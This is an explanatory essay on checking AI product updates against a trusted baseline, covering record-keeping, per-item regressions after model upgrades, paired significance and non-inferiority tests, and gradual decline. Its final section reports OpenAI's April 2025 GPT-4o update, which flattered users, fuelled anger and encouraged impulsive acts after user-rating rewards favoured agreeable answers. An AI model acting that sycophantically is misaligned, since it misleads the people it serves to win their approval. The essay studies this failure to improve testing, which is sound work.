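# Checking AI updates against a trusted baseline, and how long an earlier validation should be trusted

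## What a trusted baseline is and what a passed check shows

In AI testing, a trusted baseline is a version of a system, a configuration or a set of outputs that has passed a stated validation and serves as the standard for later ones. The idea is older than AI. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *baseline configuration* for information systems as a set of specifications that people have formally reviewed and agreed on at a given time, that can change only through a change control procedure, and that later releases build on. After each change, engineers rerun the old tests to look for anything that used to work and no longer does, a practice called regression testing.

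This practice is harder to apply to AI systems. Most products built on a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate more) use a model rented from a provider, which replaces it on its own schedule. The company renting the model also keeps changing the rest of the product.

A hypothetical retailer runs a support assistant that answers questions about returns, refunds and warranties. It consists of a rented model, a prompt (the standing instructions sent to the model with every question), an index of help pages that the software searches for relevant passages, and a tool that looks up orders. In January, the retailer's staff test the assistant on 400 questions and judge 368 of the answers (92 per cent) acceptable. The pass mark is 90 per cent, so the assistant goes live. In March, the team edits the prompt to get shorter answers. In May, the retailer cuts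 its returns window from 30 days to 14 and rebuilds the index. In June, the provider announces that it will withdraw the model, and the team prepares to move to its successor.

The January version is the trusted baseline, and the June version is a candidate until somebody accepts it. The configuration is everything that shapes the answers except the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced. It consists of the prompt, the index, the order tool, the default settings and the serving software. The March and May edits changed only the configuration.

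A regression is a loss, after a change, of something the baseline did acceptably. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), which concerns models that grade search results, defines a regression on a single test item as a "negative flip", where the baseline's grade matched the human label exactly and the newer model's grade does not. Exact agreement suits grades, but a support answer can take many correct forms. For such outputs, *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) proposes testing for consistent behaviour instead of identical text. In its example, a model receives 100 differently worded descriptions of the same programming task and must produce working code, in any style, for at least 95 per cent of them. Likewise, June's assistant may change every word of an answer as long as the number of days is right.

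An independent cross-check is a check whose errors come from a different source than those of the system or the routine check. For example, a clerk might compare the assistant's answers with the retailer's contract terms. A second language model that uses the same help pages is not an independent cross-check, because a mistake on a page would cause errors in both models' answers.

### What the record has to contain

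The January result is of use in June only if the team can reconstruct what it tested and how.

| Record | Why the retailer needs it in June |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and provider | A product name can cover several versions, and providers can serve one version differently |
| Full text of the prompt | The March edit may explain a difference that looks like the model's doing |
| Tools and their versions | A changed order lookup can spoil a good answer |
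| Retrieval data | January's answers came from January's help pages |
| Settings | Randomness, reasoning effort and length limits all alter the output |
| Test items and reference answers | A new set of questions may simply be easier |
| Grader and its instructions | A stricter grader lowers the score of an unchanged assistant |
| Date | Staff can then see which policies and uses the test covered |

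Much of this list matches the advice in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a group of government evaluators. The guide adds the exact revision of the test code and recommends keeping full logs of the tested model and any AI judge, since average scores alone are not enough. Under its advice, the grading criteria and the graders should stay the same across versions, but prompts and settings can vary with the purpose of the test. A team checking whether its old prompt still works should keep that prompt fixed, but it may adapt the prompt to find out what the new model can do. The retailer probably wants both answers, because June's model may perform below its ability on a prompt tuned to January's.

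Changes also need to be tested separately. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes how the company tested a filter for security alerts by changing one major variable at a time against a known baseline. The team tested a new prompt and a new model separately before combining them. If the retailer instead compares June directly with January and finds a four-point drop, it can't tell which of three possible causes is responsible.

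Comparing each version only with its predecessor carries a different risk, because small losses can add up. Suppose the retailer tolerates a loss of one point per change. The March edit takes the score from 92 to 91, the new index takes it to 90 and the new model takes it to 89. Every comparison passes, but the assistant ends up below the original bar of 90. So the January record stays relevant even after the team has accepted newer baselines.

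### The usual order of checks

Practice varies, but a cautious release tends to go from cheap checks on stored cases to costlier ones on real users.

1. The team runs a fixed test set on the candidate and compares the results with the baseline's, item by item as well as in total. How large a difference should count is a statistical matter.
2. People who know the subject spot-check a sample of answers, including some that the automatic grader passed.
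3. The candidate runs unseen beside the old version, an arrangement known as shadow deployment. It receives real questions and the software stores its answers, while customers see only the old version's.
4. In a canary release, a small share of customers gets the candidate first, and the team compares complaints and corrections before it goes wider. It sets the conditions for stopping in advance.
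5. The team keeps the old version ready so that it can roll back. The retailer loses this option on the day the provider withdraws January's model.

Most of these steps appear in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026), which proposes a framework for fields such as healthcare. Zhou sorts the risks into six categories, one of which is instability under change. The paper's example is an assistant, similar to the retailer's, that answers questions about a clinical research platform. Its possible failures include answers that mix old and current workflows, and weaker refusals after a model swap. To guard against these, Zhou recommends a frozen regression suite, which is a compact set of core tasks and past failures. The suite runs automatically after a new provider or model version, a change to prompt templates or retrieval ranking, or a major update to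 the documents. After any of these re-validation triggers, the earlier validation no longer counts until someone repeats or reviews it. All three of the retailer's changes are triggers.

The framework draws on earlier literature and product experience. It sets no thresholds, and Zhou concedes that nobody has yet evaluated it across organisations. It is better evidence of what careful teams consider necessary than of what works.

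A team can test whether a gate stops bad candidates by deliberately building some. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes this kind of test for software that handles support tickets, using samples of 60 tickets from each of two datasets. Removing the key safety constraints from a prompt cut the share of answers that complied with policy by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on the other, and the gate blocked that candidate. The gate also blocked a candidate with a subtler fault, which skewed the routing of tickets, although policy compliance on one dataset fell by only two points, or about one ticket in 60. A gate that sensitive will probably block some harmless candidates too, and this kind of test covers only faults that somebody has thought of.

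Running every check after every edit takes money and expert time. Zhou suggests running the full suite and adversarial tests when the provider changes or the purpose widens, but only part of the suite, with some monitoring, after a minor prompt edit. *CASPER* (2026) offers a way to choose that part by grouping test cases and first rerunning the groups that a given change is most likely to have harmed. The method has not been tested on changes to retrieval, tools or inference settings, so the retailer could not rely on it for the rebuilt index. Running fewer checks is also risky because somebody has to guess which edits are minor. GitHub found that even small prompt changes could shift a model's behaviour, and reran its evaluation after every meaningful change to the prompt, the model or the input.

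GitHub's filter was meant to reduce false alarms about passwords and keys left in code. The team treated recall, the share of real credentials that the system still reports, as a safety constraint, so a candidate that removed many false alarms but let recall fall too far would not advance. On stored test cases, the filter eventually removed 95 per cent of the false alarms and stayed within the recall limit. GitHub concluded that this result justified moving on to online experiments but did not prove how the system would behave in every production situation.

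### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When the retailer reports that the June candidate "passed", it may mean that the candidate matches January's version, that January's version was good enough, or that January's validation still applies. A regression test checks only whether the candidate matches January's version.

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) separates verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it meets the needs of its intended use. Validation requires knowledge of that use and of the people involved. Comparing a system with a baseline resembles verification, with the baseline in place of the specification. These terms are still unsettled. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) invited comments on their definitions until 6 October 2026.

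Matching the baseline means little if the baseline was wrong from the start. Suppose that 20 of the 400 January questions concerned refurbished phones. The help page listed a two-year warranty, but the contract gave only one year. Whoever wrote the reference answers copied the help page, and the assistant used the same page, so all 20 of its wrong answers passed. The assistant's true score in January was 348 out of 400 (87 per cent), which is below the bar.

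In June, the retailer tests two candidates. The first repeats every January answer, so it scores 92 per cent with no negative flips, and the retailer accepts it. The second gives the correct warranty period on those 20 questions and otherwise does exactly as well as January's version. Its true score is 92 per cent, but against the faulty answer key it scores 87 per cent with 20 negative flips, so the retailer rejects it. The comparison works as designed, but it leads the retailer to keep the wrong warranty answers. The figures are illustrative, but this can happen under ordinary conditions.

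Only a check against the facts, in this case the contract, would have exposed the warranty error. More agreement from the same source would not have helped. GitHub warns that an AI judge can agree with another model for the wrong reason, and it treats the judge's verdict as one more prediction. It also doubts labels from live use. A programmer may close a security alert because it was false, but also because the password had already been changed or the alert was blocking other work.

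A passed check doesn't show that the old validation still applies, because a baseline that was right can become wrong. The correct answer about returns was "30 days" in January, but that has been wrong since May. If nobody updates the reference answers, a candidate that still answers "30 days" will match the baseline.

### Why trust can fall when nothing visible has changed

In May, the retailer at least knew that it had a new returns policy. NIST describes evaluation results as time-bound, especially for AI, because a system's surroundings can change even if its owner leaves it alone.

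A silent break is a change that makes an earlier validation false without anyone being told. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists several ways a provider can end up serving a degraded model under the same name, such as storing the weights at lower precision, faults in the software that runs the model, and wrongly configured chat formatting. Average scores may not reveal these problems. One odd answer doesn't prove that the model has changed either, because outputs vary between runs even at the setting meant to remove randomness.

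New uses can make a test result less representative even when nothing technical has changed. If the retailer opens the assistant to business customers in April, they will ask about bulk orders and credit terms, which the January test didn't cover. The 92 per cent result will still be accurate for the kinds of questions tested, but those will be only part of the traffic. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives new and changing contexts as one of the main reasons to keep measuring after release.

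Tests also become less reliable over time. Zhou notes that fixed sets of adversarial prompts become outdated as models and their uses change. Test questions can also leak into the training data of later models, which then score better on them than on new questions. If the retailer's team keeps adjusting the prompt until the same 400 questions come out well, the score increasingly reflects tuning to those questions. The International Network's guide counts this among the most common and consequential mistakes, and advises evaluators to keep a separate set that nobody looks at during tuning.

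Finally, independent checks tend to become less frequent over time. Suppose two clerks read 50 live answers a week in January, but by June only one clerk is reading them, five a week. The assistant may be as good as ever, but the retailer has less reason to believe so, and an error like the warranty one could now go unnoticed for months. Participants in the workshops behind the report by Rao and colleagues named the difficulty of scaling human review alongside rapid rollouts as a barrier to monitoring.

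None of these developments would set off the triggers in Zhou's list, which cover only changes the team knows about. Zhou therefore also recommends rerunning selected tests on the live system at intervals. This can catch an unnoticed failure, but rerunning old questions will not reveal a new use or show that the questions themselves are out of date. There is little research on how long a validation lasts. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 262 papers on validating AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools). It classed 105 as mainly about behaviour and only 14 as mainly about whether a validation holds over time. These counts measure the volume of research rather than its quality, and a single reviewer did the screening.

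## Upgrading a model: lost answers behind a higher average score

When the retailer's provider replaces the old model, the new one will probably score higher on average, but it will also get some questions wrong that the old one got right. These negative flips don't show up in the average because newly correct answers offset them, so the team has to compare the two versions item by item.

### How often upgrades lose answers

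Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted these losses in five updates to small open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, Llama 3 to 3.1, Mistral v0.2 to v0.3, and Gemma 1.1 to 2. Each version answered each question in six public benchmarks once, using the setting meant to remove randomness. The table gives the range across the five updates. The last column shows losses as a share of the answers the old version got right.

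| Benchmark | Task | Questions | Change in accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice, many subjects | 3,000 | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7–29.3% |
| GPQA | Multiple choice, graduate level | 448 | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4–47.2% |
| GSM8K | Simpler maths problems | 1,319 | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6–23.6% |
| MATH | Harder maths problems | 5,000 | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2–55.2% |
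| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 164 | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4–25.4% |
| MBPP | Writing short programs | 500 | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1–14.0% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 included negative flips. On MMLU-Pro, moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but the new version got 365 questions wrong that the old one had answered correctly, or 12 per cent of all the questions. Mistral's update had the highest rate of negative flips, on MATH. The new version failed 248 of the 449 problems the old one had solved, although accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

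Guessing probably explains part of the high rates. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, the models had to answer without written reasoning, and the old versions got only 28 to 42 per cent right. Some of those correct answers must have been lucky, and a new version won't guess right on all the same questions. Losses were much rarer where the old version was strong. Qwen3 lost only 31 of the 1,196 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. An assistant that already gets most questions right may therefore lose answers at a rate closer to the bottom of the range, but the study covers only models with seven to nine billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading systems.

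Sheng and Lu treat a sixth update, Llama 2 to Llama 3, as a boundary case. The new model scored 29 points higher on average, and the old model gave few correct answers that the update could lose, so the estimates are imprecise.

### Predicting the losses

If a team could tell which correct answers an upgrade was likely to turn wrong, it could send those questions to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for this and scored each by how often it ranked a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that stayed correct. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

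On MMLU-Pro, upgrades mostly lost the answers that the old model was least sure of. The old model's confidence scored between 0.74 and 0.84 there as a predictor of which answers would be lost. On HumanEval it scored between 0.44 and 0.64, which is not much better than chance.

The new model's confidence worked better. It was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions, scoring 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro, and was usually enough on GSM8K. On MATH and the two programming benchmarks, signals that compare the two versions often helped. One of them, likelihood drift, measures how much the probability of a finished answer differs between the old and new models. Another, token-level KL divergence, takes the 50 most likely next words or word fragments at each step of an answer, according to the model that wrote it, and compares the probabilities the two models give them. On MATH, these signals improved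 the score by 0.055 to 0.086 for three of the five updates. They helped most often on code, though not for every update, and each HumanEval result rests on only 10 to 17 flips. Combining several signals rarely beat the best single one.

Sheng and Lu hypothesize that the difference comes from the form of the answer. A multiple-choice answer is a single choice, so confidence in it would capture most of the risk, whereas a program can look fluent throughout and still fail because of one line.

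These scores assume that somebody knows which old answers were right, which nobody does in live use. When Sheng and Lu dropped that assumption, the score for the new model's confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63 on MMLU-Pro, presumably because the new model is also less confident on questions that both versions get wrong. Scores for some of the comparison signals fell less. For example, the score for likelihood drift on HumanEval fell only from 0.80 to 0.76 for the Qwen2 update.

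Sheng and Lu then tried selective fallback, which sends the riskiest 10 per cent of questions to the old model. Choosing questions at random would catch about 10 per cent of the flips. For the Qwen2 update on GSM8K, ranking questions by the new model's confidence caught 40 per cent, and ranking them by a comparison signal caught 27 per cent. For Llama 3.1 on MBPP, confidence caught 15 per cent and the comparison signal 31. But the old model also gets wrong some redirected questions that the new one would have got right. With the comparison signals, overall accuracy fell by 0.3 points for Qwen2 and didn't change for Llama 3.1. Only Gemma's update on HumanEval showed a clear gain, of 1.8 points or about three tasks. They also chose the signals after seeing the results.

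Like a rollback, fallback requires keeping the old model in service. The comparison signals also require both models' internal probabilities, and Sheng and Lu note that closed, hosted models don't expose these.

### Regressions that a correctness score misses

An upgrade can also change how an answer works. In *ReCatcher*, Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) compared Python code written by pairs of models. Each model wrote code ten times for each of the 164 algorithm problems in HumanEval+ and the 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, which are closer to everyday software work. Their tool tests the code for correctness, scans it for faults such as syntax errors, missing imports and duplication, and measures time and memory use on tasks that both models solved.

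They examined three kinds of change. Fine-tuning trains a model further on specialised data, merging combines the weights of several models, and a release replaces one model with another from the same family. In the table, a minus sign means the share of incorrect programs fell.

| Change | Incorrect code, HumanEval+ (points) | Incorrect code, BigCodeBench (points) | A notable regression |
|---|---|---|---|
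| CodeLlama, fine-tuned on Kotlin exercises | −2.0 | −3.4 | Syntax errors up 12.9 points on HumanEval+ |
| DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on Kotlin exercises | −14.9 | −9.3 | Syntax errors up 3.4 points on BigCodeBench |
| CodeLlama, merged with the general-purpose Llama 2 | +18.7 | −6.7 | Syntax errors up 30.8 points on BigCodeBench |
| DeepSeek-Coder, merged with other coding models | −26.0 | −2.0 | Higher memory use on 9.0% of BigCodeBench tasks |
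| GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4o | −4.2 | +12.2 | Missing imports up 51.6 points on BigCodeBench |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4o-mini | −3.5 | −11.4 | Slower code on 80.5% of HumanEval+ tasks |

Abbassi and colleagues plausibly suggest that training on Kotlin, a different programming language, improved the models' logic but disturbed their Python syntax. The 80 per cent figure for GPT-4o-mini is the share of tasks on which its code ran significantly slower, not how much slower it ran.

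GPT-4o wrote fewer incorrect programs than its predecessor on the algorithm problems but more on the everyday tasks, where it often left out the import lines that load code libraries. A program without those lines fails even if its logic is sound. This regression would badly affect a product that runs the code as written, but might hardly affect a coding tool that adds missing imports automatically.

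These results come from older models (Abbassi and colleagues queried the GPT models in January 2025), so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does now. For correctness, the tool also compares totals, so it can miss lost tasks when the new model gains an equal number.

The measured change also depended on the grader. Abbassi and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to judge the code from the original and fine-tuned CodeLlama. It identified only 40 per cent of the incorrect programs, and correctness fell by three points after fine-tuning when measured by its judgements, although the tests had shown a two-point improvement.

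### A worked comparison

In this example with invented figures, a team gives the same 500 questions to its baseline and to a candidate, and uses the same grader for both.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline right | 380 | 40 | 420 |
| Baseline wrong | 42 | 38 | 80 |
| Total | 422 | 78 | 500 |

The score rises from 84.0 to 84.4 per cent, but the upgraded model gets 40 questions wrong that the baseline got right. These negative flips make up 8 per cent of all the questions, or 9.5 per cent of the baseline's correct answers.

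The 500 questions are only a sample of what users might ask, so the team needs to know how far the true change could be from the measured 0.4 points. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, set out the calculation for a closely related problem, which is checking whether a compressed or accelerated model has lost quality. Each question counts as +1 if the candidate gains it, −1 if the candidate loses it and 0 if nothing changes. (Their own formula subtracts gains from losses, which only reverses the sign.) The average is (42 − 40)/500, or 0.4 points. The variance is the share of questions that changed minus the square of the average:

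82/500 − 0.004² ≈ 0.164

The standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the average, is √(0.164/500), or about 1.8 points. The one-sided 95 per cent lower bound is 0.4 − 1.645 × 1.8, or about −2.6 points. The data are therefore compatible with a candidate somewhat better than the baseline or up to about 2.6 points worse.

If the team had treated the two scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error would have been about 2.3 points and the lower bound about −3.4. Pairing reduces the standard error because both versions answer the same questions. If the sample contains many hard ones, both scores fall, and most of the effect cancels out in the difference. Pairing helps more when the versions agree more often. Kübler and colleagues calculate that the unpaired method overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical comparison between a model and its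 compressed copy, where accuracy is near 50 per cent and about 10 per cent of answers change.

They recommend a version of McNemar's test, which dates from 1947 and uses only the questions where the versions disagree. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 82 changed answers would be as likely to be a loss as a gain. The test gives a probability of about 63 per cent that at least 40 would then be losses, so there is no sign that the candidate is worse.

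That doesn't show that the candidate is as good as the baseline. Suppose the team had used only 50 questions, and the candidate lost six answers and gained two. Its score would fall from 84 to 76 per cent. But if each of the eight changed answers was equally likely to be a loss or a gain, at least six would be losses about 14 per cent of the time. That is above the usual 5 per cent threshold, so the eight-point drop would not count as significant. A team that accepts every candidate without a significant loss can therefore pass almost any candidate by using a small enough test.

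A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the candidate isn't unacceptably worse, instead of assuming so until a loss is shown. The team fixes a margin, the largest loss it will accept, and approves the candidate only if the lower bound on the change in score stays above that loss. With a lower bound of −2.6, the candidate in the illustration passes with a 3-point margin and fails with a 2-point one. Failing means that 500 questions can't rule out a loss of two points or more, not that such a loss has been proven. If the versions were equally accurate and the same share of answers changed, the team would need about 2,500 questions for an 80 per cent chance of passing with the 2-point margin.

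The margin should depend on how much harm a loss would do. If the assistant answers 10,000 questions a month, a two-point loss means 200 more wrong answers a month, and the team has to decide whether that is acceptable. It also has to consider how far the baseline is above the minimum acceptable score. If the minimum is 82 per cent, a baseline of 84 per cent can fall by only two points. The team should set the margin before it sees the results, because seeing −2.6 first would bias it towards a 3-point margin.

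One margin may not be enough. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) considers diagnostic software with separate margins for sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update has to stay within both margins and improve at least one measure. The retailer could likewise allow a larger loss on questions about opening hours than on questions about refunds.

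### How much scores move when nothing has changed

Some of the 40 lost answers might come back if the team ran the candidate again. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. Kübler and colleagues explain that the same model can therefore give different answers depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests it is processing at the same time. They cite a 2025 study by Yuan and colleagues, which found accuracy differences of up to 9 per cent in reasoning models after changes that in theory should have had no effect. That figure is an extreme, but it is far larger than the 0.4-point gain in the illustration.

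Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, tried to separate real changes from this kind of noise. For two of the updates that Sheng and Lu studied, he ran 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times on each version, with some randomness switched on. He then applied a method from clinical psychology for judging whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. From Llama 3 to 3.1, average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Accuracy reliably rose on about 11 per cent of the questions and reliably fell on 10 per cent.

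Cacioli also compared these results with single runs at the setting meant to remove randomness. A quarter of the changes that the single runs flagged (83 of 329) were not reliable. The single runs also missed 42 per cent of the reliable changes, often because the chance of a correct answer had shifted, but not enough to turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right.

These percentages are rough. The paper gives 426 reliably changed questions for the Llama pair in one place, but shares that imply 591 in another. Its cut-off also looks too lenient for questions of middling difficulty, because it counts a shift of two correct answers in ten as reliable. If both versions had a 50 per cent chance of answering a question correctly, luck alone would produce a shift at least that large about half the time. Noise may therefore account for well over a quarter of single-run flips.

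Before blaming an upgrade for 40 lost answers, a team can run the baseline twice and count how many answers change. If 25 answers that were right in the first run are wrong in the second, the upgrade looks much less harmful. Running both versions several times and averaging the results for each question also reduces the noise, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of runs.

### Small losses over several updates

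Three one-point losses took the retailer's assistant below its pass mark. If a team allows a loss of two points per update, a system that starts at 84 per cent can fall to 74 after five updates without breaking the rule.

This 10-point loss is a limit rather than a forecast. Under a proper non-inferiority test, a candidate that is truly two points worse passes only about one time in 20. If the team only checks that the measured score fell by less than two points, the same candidate passes about half the time. Candidates with smaller losses pass more often under either rule.

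Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep", in which each new drug can be slightly worse than the last. Feng and colleagues simulated it for diagnostic software with 5-point margins. In one simulation, each proposed update was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. When the approval rule compared each update only with the latest approved version, both measures fell from about 79 per cent to about 72. When it compared updates with the original version, both stayed near 78.

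The obvious remedy is to keep the original version as a fixed baseline, but that baseline can become too easy to match as the software improves. In a second simulation, the software started at 70 per cent, and the proposed updates improved for a while before alternating between decline and recovery. This time, the software ended lower when updates were compared with the original (75 per cent) than when they were compared with the latest version (80 per cent), because an update could lose most of the earlier gains and still beat the original.

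Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far. This prevented the decline in the first simulation and kept the gains in the second, but it slows the approval of good updates. In a simulation where every update was a large improvement, average performance over the whole period was about 75 per cent, compared with 78 under the fixed baseline.

All of this assumes conditions stay much the same. When Feng and colleagues let the relative quality of the versions change over time, their stricter rule approved bad updates that happened to look good when tested. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise notes that such safeguards control errors only if the data keep coming from the same source with the same properties. The retailer broke that assumption when it changed its returns policy, so the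 team has to update the answer key and regrade January's stored answers before comparing.

Once January's model is withdrawn, the retailer can still use its stored answers to the old 400 questions but can't ask it anything new. Before each withdrawal, the retailer could run the outgoing and incoming models on the same new questions and record the difference in their scores. However, errors accumulate over successive comparisons. If each comparison has a standard error of 1.8 points, as in the illustration, the total change over five independent comparisons has a standard error of about four points. A fixed pass mark doesn't depend on any old model, but it works only if new questions are as hard as the old ones. Feng and colleagues suggest a compromise in which an automatic rule approves routine updates and human experts do a full review every couple of years.

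### When lost answers are acceptable

A rule against all negative flips would block nearly every upgrade. Gemma 2 beat Gemma 1.1 by 35.6 points on GSM8K but failed 32 of the 657 problems the old version had solved. Even an unchanged model could fail such a rule when compared with itself, because its answers can vary from run to run. Feng and colleagues also consider their strictest policy too conservative where the aim is to improve on average and occasional drops do little harm. If all mistakes are about equally harmful and users can easily correct them, an upgrade that gains 100 correct answers and loses 40 is worth having.

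This argument fails when the losses fall on particular people. In Cacioli's tests, Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but got worse in physics, where its answers improved on about two questions for every three where they got worse. Qwen3 improved in physics and got worse in law. The link between subject and change was statistically clear but weak, and it comes from only two updates and four subjects. Still, a law firm that chose Qwen3 for its higher average could have ended up with a model that was worse at legal work.

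The argument also fails when some mistakes are more serious than others. If the 42 gains in the illustration were answers about delivery times and the 40 losses were answers about refunds, the retailer would be worse off despite the higher score. A separate margin for refunds would help, but only with enough refund questions. If 100 of the 500 questions concerned refunds and the same share of answers changed, the standard error for that group would be about four percentage points, too large for a useful margin.

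Staff who have learned which of the assistant's answers they can trust may trust the new version on the same ones, and so stop checking answers it now gets wrong.

For a product of the retailer's size, the best safeguard may be to have someone who knows the policies read all 40 lost answers. That would take an afternoon at most, and it would show whether the losses are harmless wording changes that the grader marked down, random noise, or wrong refund terms given to customers.

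## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and it finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this excessive agreement sycophancy. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, ChatGPT's standing instructions, to reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

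None of OpenAI's checks stopped the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on 2 May, describes what the checks found and how the company decided to launch. Because OpenAI is describing its own mistake, outsiders have to take most of the details on trust. Willison (2025), who had criticised OpenAI's first explanation as thin, compared this one to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

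### Changes that looked good separately

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. For each update, it tests many small adjustments separately, combines them into one model and evaluates the result. Part of the training is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, which are scored on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The relative weights of the signals shape how the finished model behaves.

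The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early view was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It believes they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably increased the sycophancy further, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

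Invented numbers can illustrate how two harmless changes can do this. Someone asks ChatGPT about a bad business plan, and it could give a candid answer or a flattering one. The main signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. One change gives user ratings a fifth of the total weight. The other, such as retraining the main signal on newer data, raises the main signal's score for the flattering answer from 0.6 to 0.7.

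| Changes made | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Main signal retrained | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| User ratings added | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.74 |

Training still favours the candid answer with either change alone, but favours flattery when both are made. Testing each change separately, as GitHub did at first with its security filter, can't reveal an effect that appears only when the changes are combined. OpenAI tested the combined model, but none of the tests it used for release decisions measured sycophancy.

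### What the reviewers knew at launch

| Check | What it covered | Result in April |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Stored tests of maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talking to the model and judging how it behaves | Some testers said it felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
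| Small A/B tests | A few users get the candidate, and OpenAI compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts had a vague concern. It launched the update, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

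The testers' concern probably seemed weaker at the time than it does in hindsight. Some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style, and people who try a new version of a familiar product often find something odd about it. But OpenAI knew it had no release test for sycophancy, even though its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Good scores on other qualities were not evidence against the testers' concern, because they would have been much the same whether or not the model had become sycophantic.

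### Why the comparison missed the loss

A comparison with a baseline covers only the qualities that someone scores. The retailer's 400 questions could have the same kind of gap. If none comes from a customer who insists on a refund the policy doesn't allow, a new model that gives in to such customers can still match January's score. Adding thousands of similar questions would make the score more precise but wouldn't reveal the problem. A non-inferiority margin wouldn't reveal it either, because it limits losses only on what the test measures.

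OpenAI's measured results may even have improved because the model became less candid. If agreeable answers get better ratings, a less candid model will look better in an A/B test.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. A team can look for this kind of gap by asking, for each written requirement, which test would fail if the model stopped meeting it. This won't catch qualities that nobody has written down, so people still need to read answers without a checklist.

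A rough test for sycophancy is fairly easy to build once someone has identified the problem. For TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a reporter asked ChatGPT whether social media had made people happier, then took the opposite side in a new conversation. ChatGPT partly agreed the first time and broadly agreed the second. One pair of answers proves very little, but a few hundred pairs would give developers a score to compare between versions.

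The baseline that OpenAI restored may also have been sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, blamed the "last couple" of GPT-4o updates in a post quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). OpenAI also adjusted the restored version's system prompt, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Sycophancy may therefore have built up over several updates, as the retailer's small losses did.

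### User preference as a check

The A/B tests were not an independent check on sycophancy, because OpenAI judged the candidate partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and had trained it partly to earn good ones. If people overrate flattery, training produces more of it, and the added flattery then improves the A/B results. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) cites earlier findings that preference judgements can favour agreement over truth.

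Ratings also capture a first reaction. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its earlier and shorter explanation, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Praise that is welcome in one answer may become tiresome or harmful when it comes in every conversation.

Users helped expose the update's sycophancy within days of the launch. Users can describe what is wrong in a written complaint, whereas an average rating combines every reason for liking or disliking an answer. OpenAI could have learned more from its A/B test by asking some participants what had changed, or by scoring a sample of the answers for sycophancy.

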